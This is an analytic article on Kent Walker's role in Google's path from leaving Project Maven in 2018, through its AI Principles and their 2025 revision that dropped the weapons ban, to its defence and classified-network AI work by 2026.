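# Kent Walker and Google's move from leaving Project Maven to national-security AI, 2018 to 2026

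## Kent Walker, Project Maven and the decision of June 2018

Kent Walker is the president of global affairs at Google and its parent company, Alphabet. He runs the teams for legal matters, government affairs and content policy. In 2018 he oversaw the creation of Google's AI Principles, the company's rules for its own work on artificial intelligence, which it published that June. One section, the exclusion list, named applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and some forms of surveillance. Six days before publishing the rules, Google had told staff that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to identify objects in drone footage.

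Google dropped the exclusion list in February 2025. In April 2026 it signed a contract change (the "classified agreement") that lets the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025) use Google's AI on classified networks. Walker defended both steps, and by then he had become a leading advocate of AI for US national security. The order of events is easier to establish than how far he moved the company himself and how far he spoke for other people's decisions.

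### Walker's offices

Walker is a lawyer and former federal prosecutor who served as an Assistant US Attorney in San Francisco and Washington. He started one of the country's first technology crime units and later advised the US Attorney General on technology policy. He then held executive posts at Netscape, AOL and eBay before joining Google in 2006. In November 2017, two months into the Maven contract, he was senior vice president and general counsel, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's short biography, *Kent Walker*. Stanford Law School's *Kent Walker* (2019), a conference biography, lists him as senior vice president for global affairs and chief legal officer. In both posts he ran Google's legal and policy work.

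Walker's credit for the AI Principles comes from later biographies. The one at the end of *AI's Promise for Security and Prosperity*, his 2024 essay for the Aspen Institute, says he oversaw their creation and then became chair of the company's AI Responsibility Council. The Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Kent Walker* has almost the same sentence but names the Advanced Technology Review Council instead. In 2026 GASA, an anti-scam alliance, was still using the Aspen version. Speakers usually supply these biographies themselves, so the agreement between them adds little independent support. The claim is still plausible, since the head of legal and policy affairs would normally be responsible for company-wide rules of this kind.

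### What Project Maven did with drone footage

Project Maven began with a memo of 26 April 2017 from Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense. The memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team Project Maven* (2017), set up a team to automate part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). The team was to start with software for "object detection, classification, and alerts" and, if that succeeded, move on to other areas of defence intelligence.

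Drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and by the time someone had watched it, the situation on the ground had often changed. Project Maven applied standard machine learning to the problem. People labelled the objects in existing footage, and a neural network trained on the labelled images until it could classify an unfamiliar object by its resemblance to ones it had already processed. The software then marked likely objects in new footage, and an analyst checked them. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who ran the project, described its first goals at a conference in mid-2017, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. The software would cover 38 classes of objects, and Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work.

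*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, recounts that special operations troops in Somalia found Maven's first algorithms useless and disconnected them. They later got some use out of the software, and during one live raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong. By the end of 2018 the project had reached over 60 sites, including at least eight in Afghanistan, where Google's algorithms supported the work. The Maven team kept using those algorithms after Google's contract ended, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped its Maven work.

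Google's account of what it supplied was modest. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, by Conger and Cameron, broke the story in Gizmodo on 6 March 2018. A Google spokesperson told them that the company was providing programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its free machine-learning library, to help recognise objects in unclassified data. The spokesperson said the software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

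That account leaves out Google's engineers, who were building a product with the customer, not just giving it access to a free library. EFF, a digital rights group, noted in April 2018 that a letter from Google employees implied that the company was also lending staff and expertise. An internal timeline in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) supports this. In October 2017 General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, met 50 members of the project team at a Google laboratory. A week later a group from Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services to other organisations, visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who would use the software. Google engineers also worked on the user interface and were considering how to handle "more challenging use-cases" than detecting, classifying and, to a limited degree, tracking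 objects.

### "Not a weapons project" and "helps targeting"

Shanahan insisted in November 2019 that Maven had not been "a weapons project" and had only used computer vision to detect objects in drone video, as FedScoop's *Google's departure from Project Maven was a 'little bit of a canary'* reported. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, had made a similar point in an interview posted by CNAS (2018), the think tank where he worked. He said that drones spend most of their time watching, and that the software was there to help people understand what the drones recorded.

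Others described the same work as help with targeting. The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) reported that the team at Google was helping analysts interpret images "to better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State". It added that the Pentagon had announced in 2017 that intelligence analysts were using Maven for drone strikes in the Middle East. Cukor's remarks could support either description. In the same talk, he promised that AI "will not be selecting a target" any time soon and that it would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects".

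Both descriptions can be true because the software only labelled images, and what happened next depended on who received the labels. C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative*, an analysis from the summer of 2018, noted that faster image analysis using the same code might warn a patrol of an ambush or tell an attacking force when an enemy camp had few guards. The article added that Google had built on an open-source library, so the Pentagon could keep refining a trained algorithm as it chose. Google conceded the general point in June 2018, when Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, wrote that "we can not control all downstream uses of our technology".

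Later reporting supports the targeting description, at least as an account of intentions. Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her 2026 book, that Cukor and his backers wanted from the outset to use AI to target people and objects. She told The Wire China that even internal discussions avoided the word "targeting" for several years, partly because Maven had started as an intelligence effort and targeting belonged to operations. Shanahan's description therefore fits what Work requested in his memo better than what the founders intended. This does not show that Google knew of their aims, but its managers did foresee how the work would look. In September 2017 Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues in one of the leaked emails about a press theme that "Google is secretly building AI weapons".

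### What the contract was worth

Three figures for the deal's value circulated in 2018, none of them from the text of the contract. The lowest came from Greene, who told employees at a company meeting after the news broke that the deal was "only" for $9 million. The New York Times reported that figure, and The Intercept repeated it.

The other two figures come from a September 2017 email by Aileen Black, a member of Google's defence sales team. Black put the total deal at $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would get $15 million over 18 months. The rest presumably went to other parties, since Google had no direct contract with the Pentagon and worked through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor. The terms barred press releases without mutual consent. Google never publicly reconciled the $9 million with the $15 million, and a Google Cloud spokesperson declined to discuss the emails.

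Black also wrote that as the programme grew, "expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took this to mean that Google expected $250 million a year in revenue, but the phrase could equally refer to the Pentagon's whole budget for Maven, which Google would have had to share with other suppliers. The figure is best treated as a salesperson's hope, and it was never a term of the deal.

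Google probably valued Maven more for the government cloud business it could lead to than for its direct revenue. Black linked Maven to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud, apparently referring to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth $10 billion over ten years. She called the Pentagon's fast-tracking of Google's security certification "priceless". Greene was trying to break into the government cloud market, which Amazon and Microsoft dominated at the time.

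### The protest and Greene's announcement

Many Google employees learned of Project Maven from an internal mailing list about a week before the Gizmodo article. Some were outraged, while others thought it raised questions about machine learning that the company should discuss. By April about 4,000 had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, stating that "Google should not be in the business of war". The signatories wanted Pichai to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a clear policy against such work, according to Fox Business' *Google workers protest company's Pentagon work*. About a dozen people resigned. More than 1,000 academics eventually signed their own petition, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018).

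Greene conceded in stages. At a staff meeting in April, according to Fortune (2018), she said that Google was drafting ethical principles for the use of its technology and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them. She also said she was sorry the company had signed the contract without them. On Friday 1 June she told the cloud division that the contract would lapse. Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) quotes her as saying, "There will be no follow-on to Maven." Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) reports that, according to people at the meeting, she also said the backlash had been bad for the company. That was a commercial reason, and she gave it before Google had published any principle that the contract might have breached.

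On 7 June, the day Google published its AI Principles, Greene set out the company's official position in a post on its blog. She described the Maven work as "low-res object identification" intended above all to save lives. She wrote that Google would not seek a follow-on contract. Employees had asked the company to cancel the current contract as well, but it would not do so because "Google Cloud honors its contracts". It would work with the customer to meet its obligations in a way consistent with the new principles.

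In the same post, Greene promised more work for the military. She said Google would go on supporting "our government, the military and our veterans", and named cybersecurity, productivity tools, healthcare and other cloud projects. The Intercept had already reported on 1 June that the company was making no commitment to forgo other military contracts involving AI. The employees had objected in their letter to the business of war as such, but Google gave up only one contract and, in the AI Principles, certain uses of AI. Greene's post is evidence that Google's interest in defence work predates 2025.

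The contract ended in March 2019. Google signed it in September 2017, and Bloomberg quoted Greene as saying that the 18-month contract "ends in March of 2019". An email that Walker sent to staff around the beginning of March 2019, about the handover to another contractor, also fits that date. The Associated Press (2018), summarising other outlets, gave the end of 2019, but it also called the contract an 18-month deal, which would mean it began in the middle of 2018, months after the protest started.

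### Walker's part in the decision

Very little evidence ties Walker directly to the decision to leave. Bloomberg and The Intercept both attributed the announcement to Greene, and neither mentioned him. The Intercept also did not name him among the people on the September 2017 email chain. In her blog post, Greene credited Google's "leading AI researchers" with guiding the principles and did not mention the legal or policy teams. Walker's first documented statement on the exit is the staff email of early 2019, obtained by The Intercept (2019), in which he wrote that "we announced we would not be renewing" the contract, with "we" meaning the company. Later that year he called the exit a reset, again in the first person plural.

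The rest is inferred from his position. A general counsel's department would ordinarily review a defence contract, and would certainly take an interest in a public promise not to extend one. Greene had also made the AI Principles a condition of any further work like Maven, so whoever oversaw their drafting helped decide what Google could sell to the Pentagon afterwards. Greene and Pichai therefore probably consulted Walker before 1 June. It is not known whether he pressed for the exit, accepted it or argued against it. The evidence for his role in the AI Principles is stronger than the evidence for his role in leaving Maven, and the two are easy to confuse because they happened within a week of each other.

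There is more evidence for the years after 2018. Google's published rules are exact and dated, but they do not show how the company's internal review process applied them to a particular deal. Walker explained his reasoning in speeches and essays, though he was usually trying to persuade officials or possible customers. His messages to staff, read alongside the contracts Google signed, are the most direct evidence of the company's conduct. Outsiders know of these messages and contracts mostly through leaks and press reports, which have gaps. His 2019 email did not name the contractor that was taking over the Maven work, and Maven has for years had a classified budget and been exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

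## Google's published rules, from the 2018 principles to the 2025 revision

Sundar Pichai published the AI Principles on Google's blog on 7 June 2018. They began with seven objectives for any use of AI, such as avoiding unfair bias, protecting privacy and testing for safety, and ended with the exclusion list. Pichai called them "concrete standards" that would govern research and product development and affect business decisions. Their effect in practice depended on how the exclusion list was worded and who applied it.

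### The exclusion list

Google undertook not to design or deploy AI in four areas:

1. Technology likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and would add safety constraints.
2. Weapons, and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or "directly facilitate" injury.
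3. Technology that gathers or uses information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".
4. Technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Only the weapons item named a kind of product. The item on overall harm left Google to weigh harms against benefits. The surveillance item allowed most surveillance, and Pichai did not specify which norms applied or who would decide whether a use violated them.

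The list would not clearly have ruled out Project Maven. Injuring people is the principal purpose of a guided missile, but not of software that labels objects in drone footage. Whether such software "directly facilitates" injury is much the same question that divided Maven's defenders and critics. Greene's promise to finish the contract consistently with the principles suggests she thought at least some of the work was compatible with them.

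Pichai, like Greene, said explicitly that other military work would continue. He gave cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue as examples, and wrote that Google would "actively look for more ways" to help. Google's *AI Principles*, a later version on the company's website, omits his paragraph about this work but keeps the same list of four exclusions. Well before removing that list, Google reserved the right to change it by adding this sentence after it: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve."

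### How the reviews worked

Walker described the review process in a six-month update on Google's blog in December 2018. He said the principles were "intentionally high-level" so that they could adapt to new technology and circumstances. Someone therefore had to work out what they required of each new project, product or deal.

A responsible innovation team ran the process day to day and made the first assessment. It included ethicists, social scientists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some of them part-time. A group of senior experts from across Alphabet supplied technical and specialist knowledge. A council of senior executives handled the hardest cases, including decisions that affected several products. This is probably the council that Walker's biographies list him as chairing, though they give it two different names.

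For each case, the reviewers considered the scale, severity and likelihood of the best and worst outcomes. Google's short guide, *AI Principles review process*, compared their method to case law. Reviewers looked for precedents, consulted internal experts on topics such as privacy and security, and could recommend tests or changes to the product. They then decided whether Google should pursue the product, and that decision could become a precedent for later cases.

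Walker reported more than 100 reviews in the first six months. Most of the projects already fitted the principles. Google modified some of the others and held back a small number, but he gave no count for either group.

One project that Google modified was research on visual speech recognition, software that works out what people are saying from video of their faces. It could help people with disabilities, but it could also recover a private conversation from silent camera footage. Walker wrote that the company had changed the research to "clearly outline assistive benefits as well as model limitations" that reduce the potential for misuse. He did not specify the misuse, but surveillance is the obvious candidate. His wording suggests that the reviewers mainly changed how the researchers described their system. If so, the review clarified the system's limits for readers but would not have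 stopped anyone from building a better one.

The reviewers went further with text-to-speech software. In a 2020 update, Google explained that the reviewers had weighed its benefits for accessibility and product design against the risks of impersonation, media manipulation and defamation. They approved the technology for Google's own products, with user consent and on-device privacy and security measures. They refused to let the company release the models as open source because someone might use them to make deepfakes.

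Walker had listed deals among the things under review, but none of the cases Google chose to publish in the two updates is a military contract. So outsiders have the company's promises about Pentagon work but no example of a decision.

Walker's December update also promised an external advisory group. In March 2019 he announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which Google dissolved in early April after employees protested over one of its members. Reviewers could still consult outside experts when they thought it necessary, but Google no longer had a standing outside group to advise it.

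### Facial recognition

The best-known product that Google held back was a general-purpose facial recognition API, a cloud service that would let any customer's software identify people from images of their faces. Walker announced the decision in December 2018, near the end of a Google blog post about medical and social projects in Asia. He wrote that Google Cloud had chosen not to offer such services "before working through important technology and policy questions". Rights activists called the decision "a strong first step", according to SC Media's *Google commits to not selling general purpose facial recognition product*.

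Walker had announced a conditional delay, not a ban. He did not list the questions, set a date or say who would decide whether Google had answered them. His statement covered one division and one type of service. He also praised facial recognition as a tool for finding missing persons and wrote that more promising applications were "on the horizon". In his update on the reviews the same month, he described the decision as one to "hold off".

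On 15 January 2019 a coalition of more than 80 organisations, led by the ACLU (2019), a US civil liberties group, wrote to Pichai and Walker. The coalition welcomed the delay but urged Google to commit to never releasing a facial recognition product that governments could use. It argued that government use would let officials track who people are, where they go and whom they know, and would harm immigrants, religious minorities and people of colour most. It cited the surveillance item in the exclusion list and concluded that selling such a product to governments "will never be consistent with these Principles".

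Walker wrote as though further work on technology and policy might make the service acceptable, while the coalition saw stopping governments from using it as the only full remedy. Better technology would not have settled the disagreement, because a more accurate system would misidentify fewer people but also track everyone else more effectively.

Google Cloud did sell some services that analyse faces. Its Vision product included face detection, which finds a face in an image without identifying the person. In 2019 it added Celebrity Recognition, which identifies people, but only those on "an international roster of widely known actors and athletes", as 9to5Google's *Google Cloud unveils facial ‘Celebrity Recognition’ API that follows AI Principles* reported. A customer could use it to label film footage but not to identify a passer-by, so Google did not count it as general-purpose facial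 recognition. Before the launch, Google commissioned a human rights assessment from BSR, a nonprofit consultancy. According to Google's 2020 update, the assessment influenced the product's design and the rules for using it.

In that update, Google no longer mentioned the condition. It said it was the first major company to decide "not to make general-purpose facial recognition commercially available", and dated the decision to "several years ago", which would put it before Walker's announcement. A reader who saw only this version could easily take the decision for a permanent policy.

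It is unclear whether the delay is still in force in 2026. Google does not appear to have announced that it has resolved the open questions, or to have turned the delay into a ban. The current AI Principles do not mention facial recognition, and they no longer contain the surveillance item the coalition relied on. Google does develop the technology for its own use, which is different from selling an identification service to a police force or an army. People who submit a selfie video to sign in can choose to let Google use it to improve its facial recognition and age estimation, according to PPC Land's *Google users who delete their selfie video lose access to some features*.

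### The 2018 and 2025 texts compared

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives and the exclusion list with three principles: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The new text, still titled *AI Principles*, contains no list of applications that the company will refuse.

| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No AI for weapons or other technology mainly meant to injure people | No equivalent |
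| Surveillance | No AI for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No equivalent |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them | Human oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms to "align with" them, and with user goals and social responsibility |
| Benefits and risks | Proceed where likely benefits substantially exceed foreseeable risks | The same test in almost the same words |
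| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control", with opportunities for feedback, explanation and appeal | "Appropriate human oversight" and feedback, with no mention of explanation or appeal |
| Unfair bias | A separate objective naming race, gender, income and other characteristics | A phrase about avoiding it |
| Privacy | Notice, consent and control over the use of data | A general commitment to promote privacy and security |
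| Harmful uses by others | Four factors for judging likely uses, including how easily someone could adapt the technology to a harmful use | Testing, monitoring and safeguards, without the four factors |

In 2018 Google promised to refuse any technology whose purpose contravened principles of international law. In 2025 it kept the reference to those principles but promised only procedures intended to keep its work in line with them. The new clause is broader in that it covers AI development in general, not only technology with an unlawful purpose. But it is much weaker, because Google decides what oversight is "appropriate". The clause also lists "user goals" alongside international law without indicating which should prevail if they conflict, as they could when the user is an army.

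Google's published rules now rely mainly on a test of whether benefits outweigh risks. The 2018 principles had this test too, but they also banned weapons, however useful Google thought them. Under the 2025 text, a weapon could pass if the company judged its benefits large enough. The published rules therefore no longer prevented Google from building weapons, though this does not show that it had decided to do so. The test was still in the version that a monitoring service captured on 24 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Deploy models where benefits outweigh risks*.

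### Google's reasons and the objections

Google explained the revision in a post, *Responsible AI*, signed by James Manyika, its senior vice president for research, technology and society, and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Walker did not sign it, though he had published an essay on AI and national security six days earlier.

Manyika and Hassabis argued that AI had grown since 2018 from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people. They said that organizations including the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had since published frameworks that companies could use. They also pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI "within an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". They wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work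 together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

Only the argument about competition is a reason to drop a ban on weapons work. The spread of AI was a reason to update the principles, but as AI gains more uses, it also gains more military ones, which if anything makes a limit on those more relevant. Other bodies' frameworks might have made some of Google's objectives redundant, but Manyika and Hassabis did not claim that any of them covered weapons. They did not mention weapons or surveillance, or tell readers that the exclusion list had been removed, so readers had to compare the two texts to find that out.

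The post kept one idea from 2018 that the new principles left out. Google would still consider whether a project needed "bespoke research and development" or relied on general-purpose technology that was already widely available. Under this distinction, selling the military a standard product is easier to justify than building it a custom system.

EPIC, a US privacy group, and a group of US senators objected to the revision, the senators in a letter of 19 February 2025. In the 2019 dispute over facial recognition, the ACLU's coalition could quote a specific promise and argue that a product would break it. Under the revised principles, a critic of a similar product would have to argue that Google had misjudged the balance of benefits and risks, and outsiders rarely have the information to do that.

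Manyika and Hassabis had already offered a partial defence in their post. They wrote that the company's work would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and that its product policies and terms of use still prohibited illegal use, among other things. That reasonably answers concerns about unlawful uses, but not the objection to lawful weapons work, which the exclusion list had also ruled out. Walker gave employees his own defence of the change.

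### Reviews after the revision, and the responsibility team

Google's account of its reviews has also changed since 2018. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), published in the same month as the revision, describes requirements that models and applications must meet before launch. Executives with expertise in responsible AI examine the test results and remaining risks, then decide whether to launch. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a forum at Google DeepMind approves new models, applications go through separate reviews, and a council of senior managers and Alphabet directors advises on the long-term risks of more general AI.

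Both reports discuss launches in their governance chapters but do not mention deals with customers, which Walker had expressly included in 2018. Google may well still review such deals. But the classified agreement was a deal rather than a launch, because it gave an existing customer access to AI on new networks. The reports do not make clear who would check such an agreement against the AI Principles.

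In late August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google planned to move a team of about 90 people who work on AI responsibility out of Google DeepMind in early September. The team would join global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy and has Walker as its president. The team tests Google's models for risks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect their users, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT that cites Quartz. The move was part of a wider reorganisation of Google DeepMind after delays to its models and several prominent departures. Hassabis had stepped down as chief executive earlier in August, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down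 from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026).

Several members of the team worried that they would lose independence and access to the developers at DeepMind. DIGITIMES also reported concern that the team would become less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Helen King, the vice president who leads the team, replied that its work would not change, that it would keep its staff numbers, computing resources and access to DeepMind, and that it would continue to publish research. Google said it was bringing its safety and responsibility teams together to give them more influence over models and products.

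Separating the people who test a model from the people who want to release it has some merit. But the testers still depend on the developers for early access, and in global affairs they would work alongside colleagues whose job is to present the company favourably to governments. King gave fuller assurances about access and resources than about working alongside those colleagues. Both reports appeared before the planned date, and whether the transfer went ahead is unconfirmed. If it did, the team that assesses the dangers of Google's models is now part of the organisation run by the executive who argues publicly for Google's defence work.

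## Walker's public case for defence work, 2019 to 2026

On 5 November 2019 Walker spoke in Washington at a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to study how the Pentagon could use AI. He shared the stage with Shanahan, who had left Maven to run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and with Eric Schmidt, the commission's chairman, who had previously chaired Alphabet and still advised it. The commission's vice-chairman, Robert Work, had signed the memo that started Maven and had since become one of Google's critics.

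Walker said it had been "frustrating to hear concerns around our commitment to national security and defense", according to Breaking Defense's *Google To Pentagon*. Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* named Peter Thiel of Palantir, a rival technology company, and the Republican politician Josh Hawley as two of the people who had raised those concerns. Pentagon officials had complained mainly about China. Robert Work had objected that Google was leaving Maven while developing AI in China, where the army could use whatever the country's companies produced. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that such work would help an authoritarian government control its people and give its military access to US technology, according to Roll Call's *Google looks past Project Maven to work anew with the Pentagon*.

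Walker replied that Google did little in China beyond advertising and supporting an open-source platform. He said the company had learned from the cyberattacks of 2010, in which it lost intellectual property to hackers in China, and was more careful there than many of its peers. His reply addressed the risk of theft better than it addressed Work's objection, since anyone, including an army, can use open-source software.

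Walker said that the decision to leave Maven had concerned "a discrete contract" and was not a broader statement about working with the Defense Department. He said Google had pressed "the reset button" until it could develop principles and a review process. The first claim fits Greene's June 2018 promise of more military work. The second does not fully explain the decision, because Google had both its principles and a working review process months before the Maven contract ended and could have renewed it, but let it lapse. Defense One noted that even in November 2019, Walker stopped short of saying that Google would work on Maven again.

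Walker said Google was also helping Shanahan's centre with cybersecurity, healthcare and business automation. It was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on making AI more robust, detecting deepfakes and improving computer hardware as the old methods of shrinking chips reached their limits. It was preparing to do more in simulation, training and recruitment, and was seeking the certifications it needed to provide cloud services for classified data. "We're eager to do more," Walker said. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Defense One that the remarks seemed to show "an evolution of thinking at Google". The change was more in tone than in policy, because Greene and Pichai had offered much the same kinds of work in 2018.

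### Why Google would not build weapons

Walker ruled out weapons, saying that AI was "a nascent technology" that called for great care with weapons. He added, "We recognize the limits of our experience in that area."

Both reasons could stop applying as the technology matured and Google gained experience by hiring people or taking on related contracts. A moral objection like the one in the employees' 2018 letter would not lapse in the same way. In his reported remarks, Walker did not say that Google thought it wrong to build weapons, or that it had made a promise and would keep it. Google could therefore drop its ban in 2025 without contradicting the reasons he had given in 2019 for staying out.

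The setting partly explains Walker's wording, since an executive who wants more Pentagon contracts is unlikely to tell a room of defence officials that weapons work is immoral, whatever he believes. Walker also presented the restraint as part of a general caution about new technology, citing the speech-reading research as another example, as he did again in 2025. His wording shows that he was publicly defending the ban on practical grounds as early as 2019, but for these reasons it does not prove that he expected the ban to end.

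He also praised the ethical principles just published by the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body that Schmidt chaired. He said they were in line with Google's own and gave more attention to implementation. An ethical code for an armed force can hardly forbid weapons, so the two sets of principles must have been alike mostly in general values and procedure.

### From willingness to urgency

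Walker's public record on defence from 2020 to 2023 is thin. The clearest statement is one he recalled later, from the Aspen Security Forum in July 2023, where Google argued that the countries most likely to lead in competitiveness and AI cyber defence would be those that developed and used AI "boldly and responsibly". In 2019 Walker had defended Google's willingness to help the Pentagon, but from 2023 he was telling governments what they needed to do about AI.

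Walker developed this case in his Aspen Institute essay of October 2024, while the exclusion list was still in force. He asked whether AI would favour attackers or defenders in cyberspace, and argued that it could favour defenders if democracies approached it with the urgency of the 1960s space race. "We don't need government subsidies," he wrote. He wanted favourable regulation instead, including copyright exceptions that would let companies train AI on public data, which is a commercial request fairly loosely connected to national security.

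One passage on liability bears more directly on military sales, although Walker did not apply it to them. He wrote that a model's developers cannot foresee every misuse, and that the law should hold the organisations that deploy it, and its users, accountable for misuse they control. Greene had treated Google's limited control over later uses of its technology as a problem for the company to manage. Walker used a similar observation to argue for a division of responsibility under which an army that misused a general-purpose model would carry most of the blame.

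On 29 January 2025, on Google's blog, he set out three "national security imperatives":

1. American companies must lead in AI chips and infrastructure, with help from trade and export policies that let them outcompete China.
2. The government, "including the military and intelligence community", must reform procurement so that it can adopt AI and cloud services faster.
3. Industry and government must work together more closely on cyber defence.

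Walker was more direct in the second item than he had been before. He suggested that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, could help modernise agencies and reduce their reliance on "insecure legacy vendors", by which he presumably meant Google's established competitors.

He repeated the call for faster federal adoption on a podcast that April, according to Washington AI Network's *Google’s Kent Walker Calls for Unified Standards on AI*. In July he appeared at the Aspen Security Forum with David Petraeus, the retired general and former CIA director, and Anja Manuel, who runs the forum. The transcript, Aspen Security Forum's *Power, Security, and Influence in the AI Era* (2025), includes many remarks about weapons, nearly all from Petraeus, who predicted wars between drones flown by algorithms instead of human pilots. Walker agreed that the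 stakes on the battlefield were significant, then said the race was "even more fundamentally" about geopolitical influence and economic leadership. He compared AI to the steel and coal behind British power in the nineteenth century. Citing a book by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, he added that a country also has to spread a technology through its economy, and that the United States had often invented things that others were better at using.

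Google had removed its ban on weapons work five months earlier. The moderator asked how the company balanced commercial interests against the risk of catastrophic misuse, and Walker talked about research Google had held back and safeguards in its models. Nobody asked him about the ban, and he did not bring it up.

In February 2026 Walker attended the Munich Security Conference. Afterwards, in *Resilience in the AI era* (Walker, 2026), he called for shared defences and faster procurement, and listed some of Google's defence customers: a NATO centre, the US Department of War, and the armed forces or defence ministries of Germany, Britain and Australia. Six years earlier his examples had been healthcare and business automation. Google's report for the conference, *Staying Ahead of the Shadows* (2026), promoted a version of its cloud that runs without an internet connection, and recommended it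 for the "tactical edge", meaning units in the field, where it could speed up decisions.

The same report gives a misleading account of Google's rules. It states that in 2018 Google was the first company to publish a set of AI principles, which guide its work for the security of democracies. It then prints the three principles of 2025 without mentioning that they replaced the 2018 text or that the 2018 text had banned weapons. An official who read only this page would conclude that Google had worked under the same rules for eight years.

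### The argument and its missing step

Walker never set his case out formally, but from 2024 onwards the parts are consistent enough to assemble:

1. The United States and its allies are competing with China over AI, and any American lead is small.
2. Hostile states and criminals will use AI in their attacks, and defenders will keep their advantage only if they adopt it quickly.
3. Private companies build the best AI and the infrastructure it runs on.
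4. Democratic governments, including their armed forces and intelligence agencies, should therefore buy and use these companies' AI much faster than they do now.

This is a respectable argument for selling AI to the military, but it does not extend to weapons. None of the three imperatives mentions them, and Google could have pursued all three with the exclusion list in place. It could build data centres, sell the Pentagon cloud services and share intelligence about hackers without making anything whose main purpose was to injure people. In 2019, while the ban was in force, Walker had said much of this work was already under way. To justify dropping the ban, he would also have to argue that democracies would be significantly weaker if Google in particular refused to work on weapons, and that this mattered more than the reasons for refusing. He did not make that case in the essay, the January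 post or the two conference appearances, even though other companies were willing to do the work.

Walker could answer that the banned uses were hard to separate from the rest, as the dispute over Maven had shown. A military customer that adopts a general-purpose model will want to use it in many ways, some of them close to combat, and may avoid a supplier that could withdraw over one of them. Even cyber defence can support weapons systems. In November 2026, *Google is in talks to protect data for Trump’s $185bn Golden Dome* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was discussing data protection for the planned US missile shield. It is unclear whether such work "directly facilitates" injury.

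This is a good reason to rewrite the vague part of the weapons item, but a much weaker reason to delete its clear ban on weapons themselves. It doesn't apply to the items about surveillance and international law.

Google's commercial interest is easier to demonstrate. Its Munich report urged governments to cut procurement times to under 24 months and to avoid "buy local" rules that exclude foreign suppliers. It also advised them to use "proven templates for air-gapped, AI-ready infrastructure", which fairly describes the disconnected cloud advertised a few pages earlier. The case for faster procurement would hold even if Google had nothing to sell. The 24-month target comes from NATO's own plan. At Aspen, Petraeus complained that vested interests were protecting the Pentagon's old systems, and Manuel compared the department to the Titanic heading for an iceberg it could see. The advice on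 "buy local" rules deserves more suspicion, because a European government might sensibly accept a worse product to depend less on an American company, and Google would then lose the sale.

Walker's speeches and essays show which reasons Google was prepared to defend before officials and roughly when it started using them. They are poor evidence of why he held the position, because he might well have said the same things whether he had come to fear Chinese power, wanted the contracts, or was loyally presenting a decision made by Pichai or the cloud division. Most likely several of these were true at once. The argument can still be judged on its merits, and later evidence can test some of the factual claims it rests on.

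### Have attackers used AI to do anything new?

Walker wrote in January 2025 that attackers could use generative AI to speed up their work but "haven't yet been able to use AI to develop novel capabilities". He added that defenders were still ahead "for now". He was summarising a Google report released the same day, so the claim was limited to what the company's own investigators had been able to see.

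It was out of date within months. In June 2025 Google identified new malware that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was using against Ukraine. Malware normally carries its own instructions, but this program, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, requested commands from a language model to collect system information and copy documents, then ran them on the victim's computer. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published that November, described it as the first malware the company had seen querying a language model in live operations, and concluded that attackers had moved beyond using AI only for productivity.

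It was less clear how much this mattered. In the February 2026 edition of the same series, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google wrote that it had not yet seen state-backed hackers achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". By that stricter standard, Walker's claim remained true for another year.

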